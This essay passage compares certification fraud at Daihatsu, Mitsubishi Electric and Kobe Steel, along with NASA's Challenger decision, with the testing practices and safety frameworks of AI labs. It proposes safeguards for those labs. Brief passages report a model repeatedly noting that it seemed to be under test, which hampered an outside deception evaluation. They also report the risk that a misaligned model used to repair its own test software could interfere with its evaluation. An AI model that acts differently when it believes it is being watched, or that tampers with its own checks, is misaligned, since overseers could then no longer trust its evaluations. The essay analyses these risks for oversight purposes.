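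The company decided to include only the changes that affected performance, and extended the schedule by two weeks. In September 2021 it also began an extra check of certification documents against drawings and parts lists. The check did not cover whether the certificates agreed with the test reports, which was what mattered most in the fraud cases. Testers crashed the Rocky on the wrong side five months after the second meeting, and began cutting door trim the following year.

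The committee found no sign that the three executives knew of any cheating; they had heard about paperwork errors, not fraud. It still put the blame first on management. It accepted that a company may compete on speed, but said Daihatsu's executives had pursued speed without considering that it might lead people to cheat, and without any means of preventing or detecting cheating. They believed the company would run well if each department did its own work perfectly, so they tended to see outside checks as a waste of money. The argument is persuasive about the organization but less so about individuals, since nobody had to respond to a shortage of cars by deceiving an examiner.

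The saving was a poor one. Daihatsu halted shipments of all its models in December 2023, and its four Japanese car plants were not all running again until May 7, 2024, according to Jiji Press' *ダイハツ、国内工場全て再開 認証不正受け4カ月ぶり* (2024). In April 2024 the new president, whom Toyota had sent, hoped to resume full development by the end of the year at the earliest (BusinessLIVE, *Daihatsu to restart vehicle development after scandal*, 2024). Toyota also took over responsibility for developing and certifying the overseas models, so that Daihatsu's workload would match its resources (Toyota, 2024).

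### Why the counts differ

Reports on Daihatsu give three different totals for the number of cases.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | Daihatsu's committee, December 20, 2023 | New cases on cars built in Japan (80 on current models, 58 on discontinued ones) and abroad (36) |
| 142 | Transport ministry, December 20, 2023 | Applications for Japanese type approval (82 on current models, 60 on discontinued ones) |
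| 156 | Transport ministry, January 16, 2024 | The same 142, plus 14 that inspectors found at Daihatsu |

The counts differ mainly because the committee looked at every country where Daihatsu sought approval, while the ministry looked only at Japan. Removing the committee's 32 cases involving cars built and sold abroad leaves 142, the same as the ministry's first total. The exact match may be partly coincidence, because the ministry included the two hybrids that Daihatsu had announced in May, and the committee counted those separately.

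The committee also counted each deliberate falsehood in a test as one case, however many car models were sold on the basis of it. Two falsehoods in the same test counted as two cases. The totals therefore don't measure how dangerous the fraud was.

In nine of the 14 extra cases, staff had improperly modified the test car, and in five they had used the wrong equipment. Comparing paperwork can easily miss this kind of tampering. The ministry's inspectors found these cases in under three weeks, after a seven-month investigation that relied heavily on such comparisons.

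### The arithmetic of slack

A schedule can look reasonable at every step and still be unrealistic as a whole. Suppose a new car must pass ten tests, and each has a 95 percent chance of going well the first time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten go well is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. About four in ten such projects will need to repeat at least one test, so a schedule with no time for repeats is unrealistic even without unusually bad luck.

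Leaving room in the plan for one repeat, to use on whichever test needs it, raises the chance of finishing on time to about 90 percent. Room for two repeats raises it to about 98 percent. This reserve can be small because the tests share it and few projects will need several repeats.

The 95 percent is only an illustration, and real tests are not fully independent. A weak body structure might fail several crash tests at once. More than 60 percent of projects would then get through without trouble, but the rest would need several repeats at once, so a reserve of one would help them less. Whether a test goes well also depends on more than the car's performance, and a plan has to allow for mistakes in running it. The Rocky's right-side test went wrong because somebody crashed the car on the wrong side.

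The same calculation gives managers a way to detect trouble. At these odds, a firm has only about an 8 percent chance of releasing five models in a row without repeating a test. One Daihatsu employee wrote that there had been no delays for years, which the development division took as proof that it had mastered short development. But some of those successes were false, and each false certificate made a schedule look achievable and hid the evidence that would have shown management its mistake. Planners then used that schedule as the standard for the next car.

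### Experiments on goals and cheating

Investigators can't test whether Daihatsu's staff would have cheated under looser schedules, but psychologists can run experiments to test whether demanding goals lead people to cheat. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had roughly 150 students make words from sets of letters over seven rounds. They told one group to do their best. They gave two other groups a goal of nine words per round, and paid one of those groups for reaching it. The students marked their own work, and the researchers later compared the students' reported scores with the words they had written.

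Students who missed a goal overstated their scores more often than students who were simply doing their best. They did so even without money at stake, and especially when they had fallen just short. The study resembles a company-run certification test in that the result is a pass or a fail and the person who wants the pass also reports it.

Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon separated the effect of a target from the effect of pay in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (2010). They also used a word game, and paid people for reaching a target, for each word, or for doing better than others. People produced about the same amount under all three schemes, but those with a target cheated significantly more, so pay alone doesn't explain the extra cheating. Someone one word short of a target gets no bonus, but can get all of it by inventing a word.

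Evidence that time pressure itself makes people dishonest is much weaker. Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer (2012) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. In two experiments with 72 participants each, people who had only seconds to answer appeared to lie more. Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated the second experiment with 428 people, and again with 297, and found no such effect.

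David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez (2014) found that a series of high goals led to more cheating, and proposed that the effort wears down self-control. That explanation is in doubt because research on this kind of exhaustion has replicated poorly. In a joint study by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) found an effect close to zero. Goals may still encourage cheating, but probably for some other reason.

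Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of goal-setting theory, also disputed the wider conclusions. They argued in 2009 that critics relied on anecdotes and blamed goals for the faults of badly run companies. This only partly counts against the committee's account of Daihatsu, which also blamed bad management. Students inventing words for small sums are in a very different position from engineers certifying cars, so the experiments cannot show how much fraud a tight schedule will cause. They do suggest that fraud is more likely when people mark their own work against a fixed target and have just missed it.

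### Testing time at AI labs

A low score is the convenient result for an AI lab, and rushed testing tends to produce one even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 attempts on average. Testers have a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one success if they try once, 34 percent if they try eight times, and 92 percent if they try 50 times. A tester who stops early can report an accurate score that badly understates what a criminal could achieve with more attempts.

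The best-known complaints concern OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week before its launch that May. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough, though it was not the best way to run the tests, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

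The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days to test them, while earlier testers had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made it more efficient. That same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that better elicitation would probably raise the scores.

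These accounts show that testing was hurried, at least for some people, but not that a longer test would have changed a decision. OpenAI's answer about automation is also reasonable. A lab that has already built its tests can run them on the next model much faster, and a small update needs less study than the first model of a new generation. But automation helps less with the open-ended search in which, by that tester's account, GPT-4's abilities took two months to appear.

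Some documents from 2026 give the dates of testing, so readers can judge whether testers had enough time. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, received an early version on January 24, 2026, and a second version two days later. The model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5, less than two weeks after Apollo first received access, without Apollo's assessment but with its own results to rely on.

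Anthropic disclosed in the same document that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software for testing Opus 4.6. It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the case shows how a deadline can weaken a test even when staff don't skip anything or misreport a figure. They took a shortcut that they would presumably have avoided with more time.

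A tester may spend the first week of access getting the software to work, so setting the dates of access is not enough. The number of hours and attempts in each test matters as much, as the longer run of the RNA test on Mythos 5.1 suggested. As models become able to work on a problem for longer, testing them fairly also takes longer, so a testing period that was adequate for last year's model may be too short for this year's.

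### Safeguards

Daihatsu's committee recommended schedules with some slack, or at least ones the company could change when something went wrong. It also wanted more test cars, and suggested that Daihatsu consider banning the use of development crashes for certification. A lab could adopt versions of all three.

The simplest safeguard is a minimum test period. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Apollo had eight full working days with Opus 4.6 before the release. A minimum costs the lab some weeks of sales on every model, even those that needed only a week of testing, and a rival without the rule gains that time. A lab can also comply only on paper, by starting the clock with an unfinished version of the model, withholding the version without safeguards, or leaving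 the testers to wait half the period for working access. The lab should therefore start the clock only when the testers have a version close to the final one and everything they need to test it, and stop it whenever they lose access. If a later change could affect some of the results, the clock should restart for those tests.

Rules about time can backfire, because a deadline for finishing a test creates the same pressure as a deadline for releasing a product. Only a minimum duration works against that pressure. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a new round of evaluations every three months. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, and disclosed that it had completed one round three days late. Critics could see the change as a lab relaxing its own rule.

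Testers also need a release date that can move. A lab can postpone a release by a week at fairly short notice, more easily than a carmaker, which must book factories, suppliers and dealers months ahead. In July 2025, OpenAI held back its first openly downloadable language models in years to run further safety tests, then released them in August. Postponing is harder when a lab has promised the model to customers or a competitor is about to launch. Marketing departments will object to announcing a date only after the tests are complete, but doing so would avoid much of this difficulty.

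A lab should postpone a release whenever a test is incomplete or inconclusive, whatever the model has scored so far. If it postpones only when a model scores high, its testers learn that high scores make them unpopular, which gives them another reason not to test thoroughly. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to postpone the release of Opus 4.6 because Apollo's work on it was unfinished, or at least explain publicly why its other evidence was enough. The delay should also be automatic. At Daihatsu, the schedule could change in principle, but someone had to ask for the change and was then held responsible for it.

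Neither rule helps if a firm cannot repeat a test. A carmaker has to build a spare prototype that it may never use, though the calculation above suggests that one shared spare provides most of the benefit. A lab can copy its model for free, so its reserve consists mainly of computing power, engineers and, above all, outside experts, whom it must book and pay for days it may not need. Managers are always tempted to use an idle reserve for something else. When Daihatsu used the same car for the rehearsal and the official test, it got more use out of each prototype but lost its only protection against a mistake. A reserve for tests therefore needs its own budget, which product teams cannot draw on when they run late.

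Repeating tests can also bias the results. Testers who rerun only the tests whose results they dislike will drift toward the answer they want, even if they conduct each run honestly. A carmaker would repeat a failed test until the car passed. An AI lab might rerun a test after a surprisingly high score but accept a surprisingly low one. Testers should decide before they begin what would justify a repeat, apply that rule whether or not they like the result, and report every run.

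Finally, somebody must be able to stop a release. Toyota's managers now consider at each project milestone whether there are enough cars and time for certification (Toyota, 2025). They were doing this on 35 projects by February 2025. The practice brings the problem to the people who can solve it, but a group can approve a tight schedule without any member feeling responsible. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a release. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came closer to naming an individual, giving the decision jointly to the chief executive and a designated officer for the policy.

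Relying on a single named person could create a bottleneck, and if that person is cautious, they may hold up a useful product for weak reasons. The greater risk is that they never use their power to delay a release. Someone who has to interrupt a launch already under way, and justify it to impatient colleagues, is much like a Daihatsu engineer asking for two more weeks. Withholding a signature is easier than raising an objection, so the release should require that person's written approval, including a statement that the tests had the time and resources in the plan. If the lab also publishes how often the person has refused, outsiders can see whether the power is real. A long run of approvals without a single delay would be as suspicious as five new cars in a row without a repeated test.

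## Stopping shortcuts from becoming normal practice

Staff at Mitsubishi Electric's Nagasaki Works tested railcar air conditioners at the wrong temperature from 1985 or earlier until June 2021. Each new team leader learned the shortcut from the previous one as part of the job. A tight schedule can explain why an engineer falsifies one certificate, but it explains much less about a practice that lasted for decades. To prevent such practices, a firm has to understand how breaking the rules becomes routine.

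### The Challenger launch decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for more than four years that gas was damaging the rings.

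The designers expected no damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers traced the erosion to holes in the putty that shielded the ring, changed how workers applied the putty, and considered the problem explained. The shuttle kept flying and nobody was hurt. When erosion returned in February 1984, the engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, and began to treat some erosion as normal. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and gas reached the backup ring, but the engineers found an explanation for this damage too.

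Engineers openly reported the damage to the rings, and managers formally reviewed it before the next flight. Vaughan argued that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it, so people who followed the procedures ended up accepting a risk they would have refused at the start. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But they had approved so many flights with damaged rings that they struggled to show why this one was different, and their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident put more weight on schedule pressure and poor communication. Both accounts could be right, since people under pressure are more willing to accept an explanation.

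A lack of harm so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. If the managers were right, it was almost 100 percent. The safe flights were likely under either estimate, so they were little help in choosing between the two, even though one risk was a thousand times the other.

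### How wrongdoing becomes routine

NASA's engineers recorded the damage honestly, so Vaughan's account doesn't explain how a whole team comes to forge its records. *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, 2003) addresses that problem and describes three processes that strengthen one another.

Wrongdoing becomes routine when someone makes a dubious choice, it works, and colleagues build it into their procedures. After that, nobody has to decide to do wrong, because each person only performs a step. People also rationalize what they do by telling themselves that nobody gets hurt, that they have no choice, or that they owe it to their colleagues or the company. Established staff then teach the practice to newcomers, often gradually. A newcomer who has doubts sees respected colleagues doing the work calmly, and has usually taken part before fully understanding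 it.

Ashforth and Anand built this theory from published cases, so it explains past scandals better than it predicts which firms will have one. It is useful in practice because it shows that removing the original pressure may not be enough, since a team can keep using a shortcut after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

### Mitsubishi Electric's railcar air conditioners

The Japanese standard prescribes a cooling test with air at 33°C outside the railcar and 28°C inside, so the unit's two air intakes need air at different temperatures. The test room on Nagasaki's production line was a single undivided space. The plant had a suitable room elsewhere, but a manager told Mitsubishi Electric's investigative committee that testing a unit there would take two to three hours, including moving it by crane, and one production line could make ten small units a day. Testers instead ran the units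 at the factory's ambient temperature.

Some customers, who might order 20 or 30 units at once, wanted a test record with at least ten figures for each unit. Around 1990 a tester wrote a program to save work. It randomly varied the results of the model's development test within the permitted range to produce a plausible record for every unit. The program first ran on one computer near the production line. Later the plant kept it in a shared folder so that team leaders could use it from their desks. One team leader recalled being shocked on taking over the job and asking whether this was right. The predecessor answered that they had always done it this way and told the newcomer to do the same.

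Testers told their managers that they converted the factory-temperature results to the standard conditions. Such a conversion would need humidity readings, but the test room had no instrument to take them. Several managers had doubts, but none of them asked to see the calculation. One suspected that the conversion could not work so well, but thought it better not to investigate because the problem might grow.

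The staff's main justification, as Mitsubishi Electric's summary put it, was that "there is no problem as long as there is no actual quality issue". They regarded the development test as the real one, and the production test as a check that the unit switched on and ran. They may have been right about the product, since every unit met its rating when the company recalculated the cooling capacity from ten years of surviving records. But the program would have produced an equally good record for a faulty unit.

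In other cases the shortcut grew out of good results, as it had at NASA. Staff tested the heating of one model properly for the whole of the first train. Its capacity was always around 150 percent of the rating or more, so the quality and design sections agreed to stop testing it from the next train onward, without telling the customer. At Tokan, a subsidiary that makes rubber parts, staff began testing all industrial parts in November 2008 and found that many missed the values in the customers' specifications. They decided case by case whether to ship them. In October 2014, the heads of the technical and quality departments attended a meeting at which Tokan set its own pass mark based on its past results. Managers on transfer from Mitsubishi Electric took part in these practices and later explained that there had been no quality problems for years.

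A shortcut is also hard to end once other people have relied on it. For years Nagasaki's staff passed new designs that reached only 95 percent of their rated cooling capacity, although the standard required 100. Around 2010 a department head learned of this and ordered them to stop. They stopped for new designs but continued for repeat orders until 2021, because correcting an old design might have revealed that the units already sold fell short of the standard.

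Staff did some of the tests they called impossible when a customer was likely to notice. One customer actively inspected the plant, and its units got the full waterproof test, which other customers' units did not. From 2019, another customer wanted continuous readings from the cooling test, which the program could not supply, so staff took that customer's units to the proper room. The equipment was a real obstacle to testing every unit, but the plant could still have told customers what it could and couldn't do.

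The committee then investigated all 22 of the company's sites in Japan. It had found 18 cases by October 2021. Mitsubishi Electric reported a total of 148 in May 2022 and a final count of 197 that October. The company classed 112 of these as intentional, and management was involved in 62 of the 112. It attributed the other 85 to negligence, mostly by people who did not know a rule or had made a wrong assumption about it.

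Negligence was common at many sites, but the intentional cases were concentrated in certain business divisions, and five sites had no cases of either kind. This fits the idea that people learn such practices from their colleagues, but doesn't prove it. The divisions also sold different products, and divisions with detailed customer contracts had more requirements they could violate.

### Why three inspections missed it

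Mitsubishi Electric inspected its own operations for misconduct in 2016, 2017 and 2018, more thoroughly each time, but managers at Nagasaki kept the main problems out of their answers in all three inspections.

The 2016 inspection followed a scandal over fuel economy figures at a Japanese carmaker. Head office asked plants to check the figures on which their products competed, and let them choose the method. Nagasaki's quality managers thought the request covered only development tests, but it also covered data given to customers. They wrote on their form that automatic recording left no room to manipulate the cooling test, but staff could lower the recorded temperatures in the system. Head office visited the makers of four products to check more closely, but did not visit Nagasaki.

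In 2017, only two of the form's 20 questions were directly about misconduct. Head office thought people might hesitate to answer direct questions honestly, and hoped to find misconduct by asking about risks instead. The air-conditioning department replied that it had nothing to improve. A colleague in quality assurance found this hard to believe and sent the form back. The department then admitted to some room for improvement, but still no misconduct. The responsible manager told the committee that the production tests had of course come to mind, but that quality was fine and the matter was hard to raise. No department in the company reported misconduct that year.

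The 2018 inspection, prompted by the discoveries at Tokan, was much better and covered 150 departments. Section chiefs had to compare real test data with contracts and standards, and managers at each level then individually interviewed those one level below. The business groups rechecked 127 departments, and a head-office team visited 11. Together they found about 90 breaches at 26 affiliated companies and 13 of the company's own sites.

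At Nagasaki, the section chiefs met on December 17 and 18 to decide what to tell their department head, who had come to the plant only two years earlier, about the factory-temperature tests and the missing waterproof tests. Several of them hoped to treat both issues as no problem, because they saw no way to fix them. They still told the department head about both on December 19, and the department head hesitated to leave out the cooling tests. One chief then produced a specification that did not mention the Japanese standard. Although other customers' specifications did mention it, the department head agreed to leave the tests out. The plant manager heard about only two smaller matters, and head office did not choose Nagasaki for a visit.

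In all three years, the information had to pass through people who would suffer if it came out. The committee still thought it reasonable for a company of this size to work through its managers, since outsiders would lack the technical knowledge to find much. The 90 breaches give this view some support. But the committee's chair, Hiroshi Kimeda, was not a detached judge of the question, because after the 2018 inspection the company had asked Kimeda and colleagues for their opinion of the inspection's scope and method.

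When many breaches turned up in 2018, nobody at head office asked why the 2017 inspection had missed them. One official explained that finding so many had seemed to show that the process now worked. Regular audits did not make up for this. When auditors visited Nagasaki in May 2018, they mostly interviewed managers, and they spent their hour on the factory floor looking at platform doors, which were then the plant's main quality problem.

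The practice finally came to light on June 14, 2021, because an employee studying how to automate the inspections had to find out what they involved. A company-wide staff survey then provided much of the information about other sites.

### What drift would look like in AI testing

AI labs have run dangerous capability evaluations for only a few years, so none of their testing practices can be as old as Nagasaki's. But they release models every few months, and each release is a chance to skip something that seemed unnecessary last time. None of the examples below is falsification.

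A lab may reasonably skip tests for a minor update, because nobody can run every test on every version. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. The danger is that small updates add up. If each of four updates represents 1.5 times as much effective computing power as the one before, the last represents about five times as much as the original. Anthropic's October 2024 policy addressed this by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, and requiring another after a fourfold increase. A lab that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would never reach that threshold with updates of this size.

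Reusing an old result is a similar shortcut. In its April 2025 article on OpenAI's hurried testing, the *Financial Times* also reported that the company often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. A former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. That may well be true, but Nagasaki's staff said much the same about production units and the development model. A lab can support the claim by repeating a few of the tests on the final version.

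Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer show that they fall short of a threshold, and the lab has to rely on judgement. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of the ability to do AI research. Its case that the model could not replace a junior researcher rested partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought it could. Their judgement may have been better evidence than a saturated test, but judgement is easier to adjust without noticing, because nobody can look up what the same 16 people would have required a year earlier.

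A rule change is most suspicious when it comes shortly before a release. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard then known as ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute to meet its own requirements. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's version history. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing whether the company changed the rule for the reason Greenblatt gave or because it found the rule impractical while preparing for the release.

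### Changes to the safety frameworks

All three labs have rewritten their safety frameworks since first publishing them in 2023 and 2024. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Date | Lab | Change | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Regular evaluations every six months instead of every three | Less rushed testing |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for its thresholds, and a plan for models that deceive their developers | Experience with the first version, and advice from experts |
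| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed from the capabilities that the framework tracks | Usage policies and rules for model behavior suit this risk better |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Permission to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The overall risk may have changed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation, and wider coverage of models that might resist human control | New research on these risks |
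| February 2026 | Anthropic | End of the promise to stop training, even alone, if its safeguards were inadequate | Rivals would carry on, and the strictest safeguards need joint action |

Some changes loosen the rules and others tighten them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Critics nevertheless argue that labs tend to add rules about distant risks and loosen those that are about to constrain them. Anthropic's February 2026 change drew the most criticism, because the promise to stop had been central to its original policy. Chris Painter of METR worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

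Anthropic said in its defense that it had based the old policy on the hope that other labs and governments would adopt similar limits, and that this had not happened. By 2026 governments had done little, and the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that testing methods were not yet good enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. OpenAI's own clause about rivals required it to confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

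The defenders are right that a promise no one can keep does harm. Nagasaki had accepted test requirements that its production line could not meet, so its staff invented results. A lab that admits it will not keep a rule is more honest than one that keeps the rule on paper but always concludes that its models don't trigger it. But competition will still be a reason to drop limits next year, whatever the models can do by then. If it justifies dropping one limit, it seems to justify dropping any of them.

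Labs have also taken some precautions that their rules did not clearly require. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not yet established that it did. When shortcuts are becoming normal, people usually resolve such doubts in favor of less caution.

### Open revision and quiet departure

Anthropic made its February 2026 change deliberately, published the new text and gave its reasons, which people criticized. This was not normalized deviance in Vaughan's sense, which would have meant drifting into the change because earlier releases had gone well. Someone who thinks the decision was reckless disagrees with the company's judgement, and better record-keeping would not resolve that disagreement.

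Some public changes are hard to find because few readers would compare the old and new documents. OpenAI published a list of changes with its April 2025 framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but pointed out that the list omitted one change. The old version had called for tests of models that had received extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, and the new one required this only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release.

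A lab can also reinterpret its safety framework without changing the text. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Both readings are possible. The problem is that OpenAI explained which one it meant only when the difference affected a particular model.

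Practice may also change while the rule stays the same. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety document, about three weeks later. The company had pledged to report on the safety of major new models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. Sixty British politicians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its pledge. The three-week delay did little harm in itself, but if a lab can postpone its safety report by calling a public release experimental, it can do so with every model.

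We can fairly judge a change by whether an outsider could have learned of it, and the reason for it, before the lab relied on it. Anthropic's 2026 revision meets this standard. The insider rule of May 2025 meets it only on a generous interpretation, and the other three cases do not clearly meet it. At Nagasaki, customers did not learn of the change for 36 years.

### Written waivers

Even good rules need exceptions. A waiver is written permission to depart from a rule in a particular case. It replaces an unreported shortcut with a recorded decision by a named person.

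Waivers can become routine too. After the damage of April 1985, NASA formally barred further shuttle launches until engineers had resolved the O-ring problem, then waived the bar for six flights in a row before the Challenger disaster. The presidential commission found that the senior officials who approved the final launch knew of neither the bar nor the waivers. At Tokan, the committee found that employees believed an internal "special acceptance" procedure allowed them to ship parts that missed the specification without asking the customer. Their paperwork was in order, but the customers, who alone could properly give permission, never saw it.

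An AI lab's waiver should therefore name the test, the reason for omitting or changing it, the evidence that doing so is safe and the person who approved it. The waiver should apply only to the model it was written for and expire within a few months. Each renewal should require approval from someone more senior than the original approver, and after two renewals the lab should have to restore the test or change the rule openly. The lab should tell those who rely on the test, such as a government body or the readers of a system card, about the waiver before it releases the model.

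The main drawback of waivers is the paperwork, which busy people may avoid by not asking for one. Mitsubishi Electric's committee warned in 2022 that preventive measures could overburden the workplace. A short form helps, and so does counting the waivers for each test. The rule is probably wrong if staff need a waiver for every release, and if no one ever asks for one, managers should check whether people still follow the rule.

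### A public change log

A change log lists every revision of a framework with its date and reason. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. A lab can still release a model under the changed framework before explaining the change.

The omission that Adler found suggests that a lab should not choose which changes to list. It can publish a full comparison of the old and new texts, which software produces in seconds, and add its explanations. For each change, the lab should also state whether it affects a model already being tested. Readers could then see whether a rule had changed just before a release, and the lab could explain why.

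However, when labs publicize changes to their frameworks, critics who count the revisions reward vagueness. A lab with precise rules will have to announce and defend many changes, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing will never need to make any. Critics would do better to ask how much a framework commits the lab to, and whether that has grown or shrunk.

### Rules fixed before the results

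People judge a rule differently once they know what they stand to lose from it. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) provide some evidence of this from large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed in those years, but a plausible explanation is that researchers had previously been choosing the outcome that looked best.

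A lab can likewise set its tests, pass marks and amount of elicitation before the first run. Anthropic did part of this for Claude Mythos 5.1 when it set a result that would count as notable on each automated test. The model reached four of the five, and Anthropic still judged, perhaps rightly, that it had not crossed CB-2. Setting a number in advance does not constrain a lab unless the lab also commits to what it will do if the model reaches that number. For example, Anthropic could have committed to a further study by outside experts if the model reached three or more of the notable results.

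Rules written in advance will sometimes be bad, because a test may turn out to contain errors or measure something irrelevant. The lab should then be free to correct the rule, but should report the verdict under both the old rule and the new one. The change is harmless if the verdicts agree, but if they differ, the lab should follow the stricter one for the current model and apply the correction from the next model onward.

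### Review by people new to the work

Newcomers repeatedly noticed the problems at Nagasaki. The team leader who inherited the program was shocked by it. In 2017, someone newly responsible for the electrical insulation tests read the old instructions, saw that required tests were missing, and devised a fixture that made it possible to run them safely. The employee who uncovered the main fraud in 2021 was looking at the inspections for a new purpose.

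Noticing the problem was not enough to stop it. The team leader deferred to a predecessor. Nobody reported the 2017 discovery above the head of the test team, so staff ran the tests on new designs but kept omitting them for old ones. The department head in 2018, who was also fairly new, relied on the section chiefs for the facts. A reviewer in this position needs the original documents and raw data, and someone to report to outside the team.

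What the reviewer does also matters. In October 2019 Mitsubishi Electric's head office asked plants to review procedures that nobody had updated for years, and warned them not to mark a document "no change" just because the method had not changed. The Nagasaki plant's own staff did the review, and a month later the plant replied that it had found nothing new. A newcomer at an AI lab could instead take the published framework and the last system card and try to repeat one test from the written instructions alone. The newcomer would record a finding each time a colleague had to explain that the team doesn't actually do it that way.

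The committee's objection to outsiders applies here, because a newcomer may mistake a sound technical choice for a shortcut or miss a subtle shortcut. Pairing the newcomer with an experienced tester from another team would reduce both errors. The review should happen in the newcomer's first few months, while the lab's habits still seem strange to them, and with little notice to the team. The committee similarly suggested that occasional surprise audits would be enough, since every site would then have to reckon with the next one. A lab that hires quickly has a steady supply of newcomers who could do these reviews.

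## Separating testers from those who need the result

At Nagasaki, people who noticed a shortcut usually worked for someone who relied on it. A firm can avoid this by employing people to check the tests and having them report to a boss who doesn't need a particular result. Kobe Steel, a Japanese maker of steel, aluminum and copper, employed checkers but had them report to bosses who did need particular results, and some of the checkers helped to falsify results.

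### Kobe Steel

In June 2016 a Kobe Steel affiliate that makes stainless wire was found to have broken Japan's industrial standards law. Head office extended its audits to customers' specifications in April 2017, and in August it told the whole group to inspect a year of its own shipments. The aluminum and copper division started early and had found altered test data by the end of that month. Kobe Steel (2018) counted 525 affected customers by late October 2017, and outside investigators then found another 163. The metal had gone into cars, aircraft, trains, air conditioners and drink cans. When a product missed the agreed strength or dimensions, staff changed the figure on its test certificate. Sometimes they measured one section of a product where the contract required two, and invented the second measurement.

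The division was under pressure to earn more. Fortune (2017) reported that its recurring profit fell by 20.5 percent, to 12 billion yen, in the year to March 2017. Head office judged each business mainly by its profit and left the plants to run themselves. According to Kobe Steel's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017), the plants were so eager to contribute that they accepted demanding specifications without checking whether they could meet them, and some did not know what their processes could achieve. They then had to keep their machines busy and deliver on time, even when the metal did not meet the specifications.

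Two groups at the plants should have stopped the bad metal. Quality control staff decide how to inspect a product and whether it passes. Quality assurance staff check that the inspection was honest and are responsible for what the plant ships. The Japanese steel industry's federation says in its guidelines that quality assurance should be independent, but the plants involved put both groups in one department.

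Career paths at Kobe Steel tied inspectors even more closely to production. Employees rarely moved to another site, but they could move between manufacturing and quality jobs within their own. Some who had taken part in the falsification became supervisors, and the company believes that their staff received implicit instructions to continue it. An inspector who questioned a certificate might have been questioning the boss's earlier work, or that of a department the inspector would soon join.

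Some of these people became executives. Two former executives had falsified data before their promotion, and afterward they neither told the board nor stopped the practice. Two other executives knew about it from plants where they had once worked, and did not tell the head of the division. Another learned of it in April 2017 and decided to phase out the substandard products. If a firm cheats for long enough and promotes from within, its senior managers will include people with a personal reason to keep quiet.

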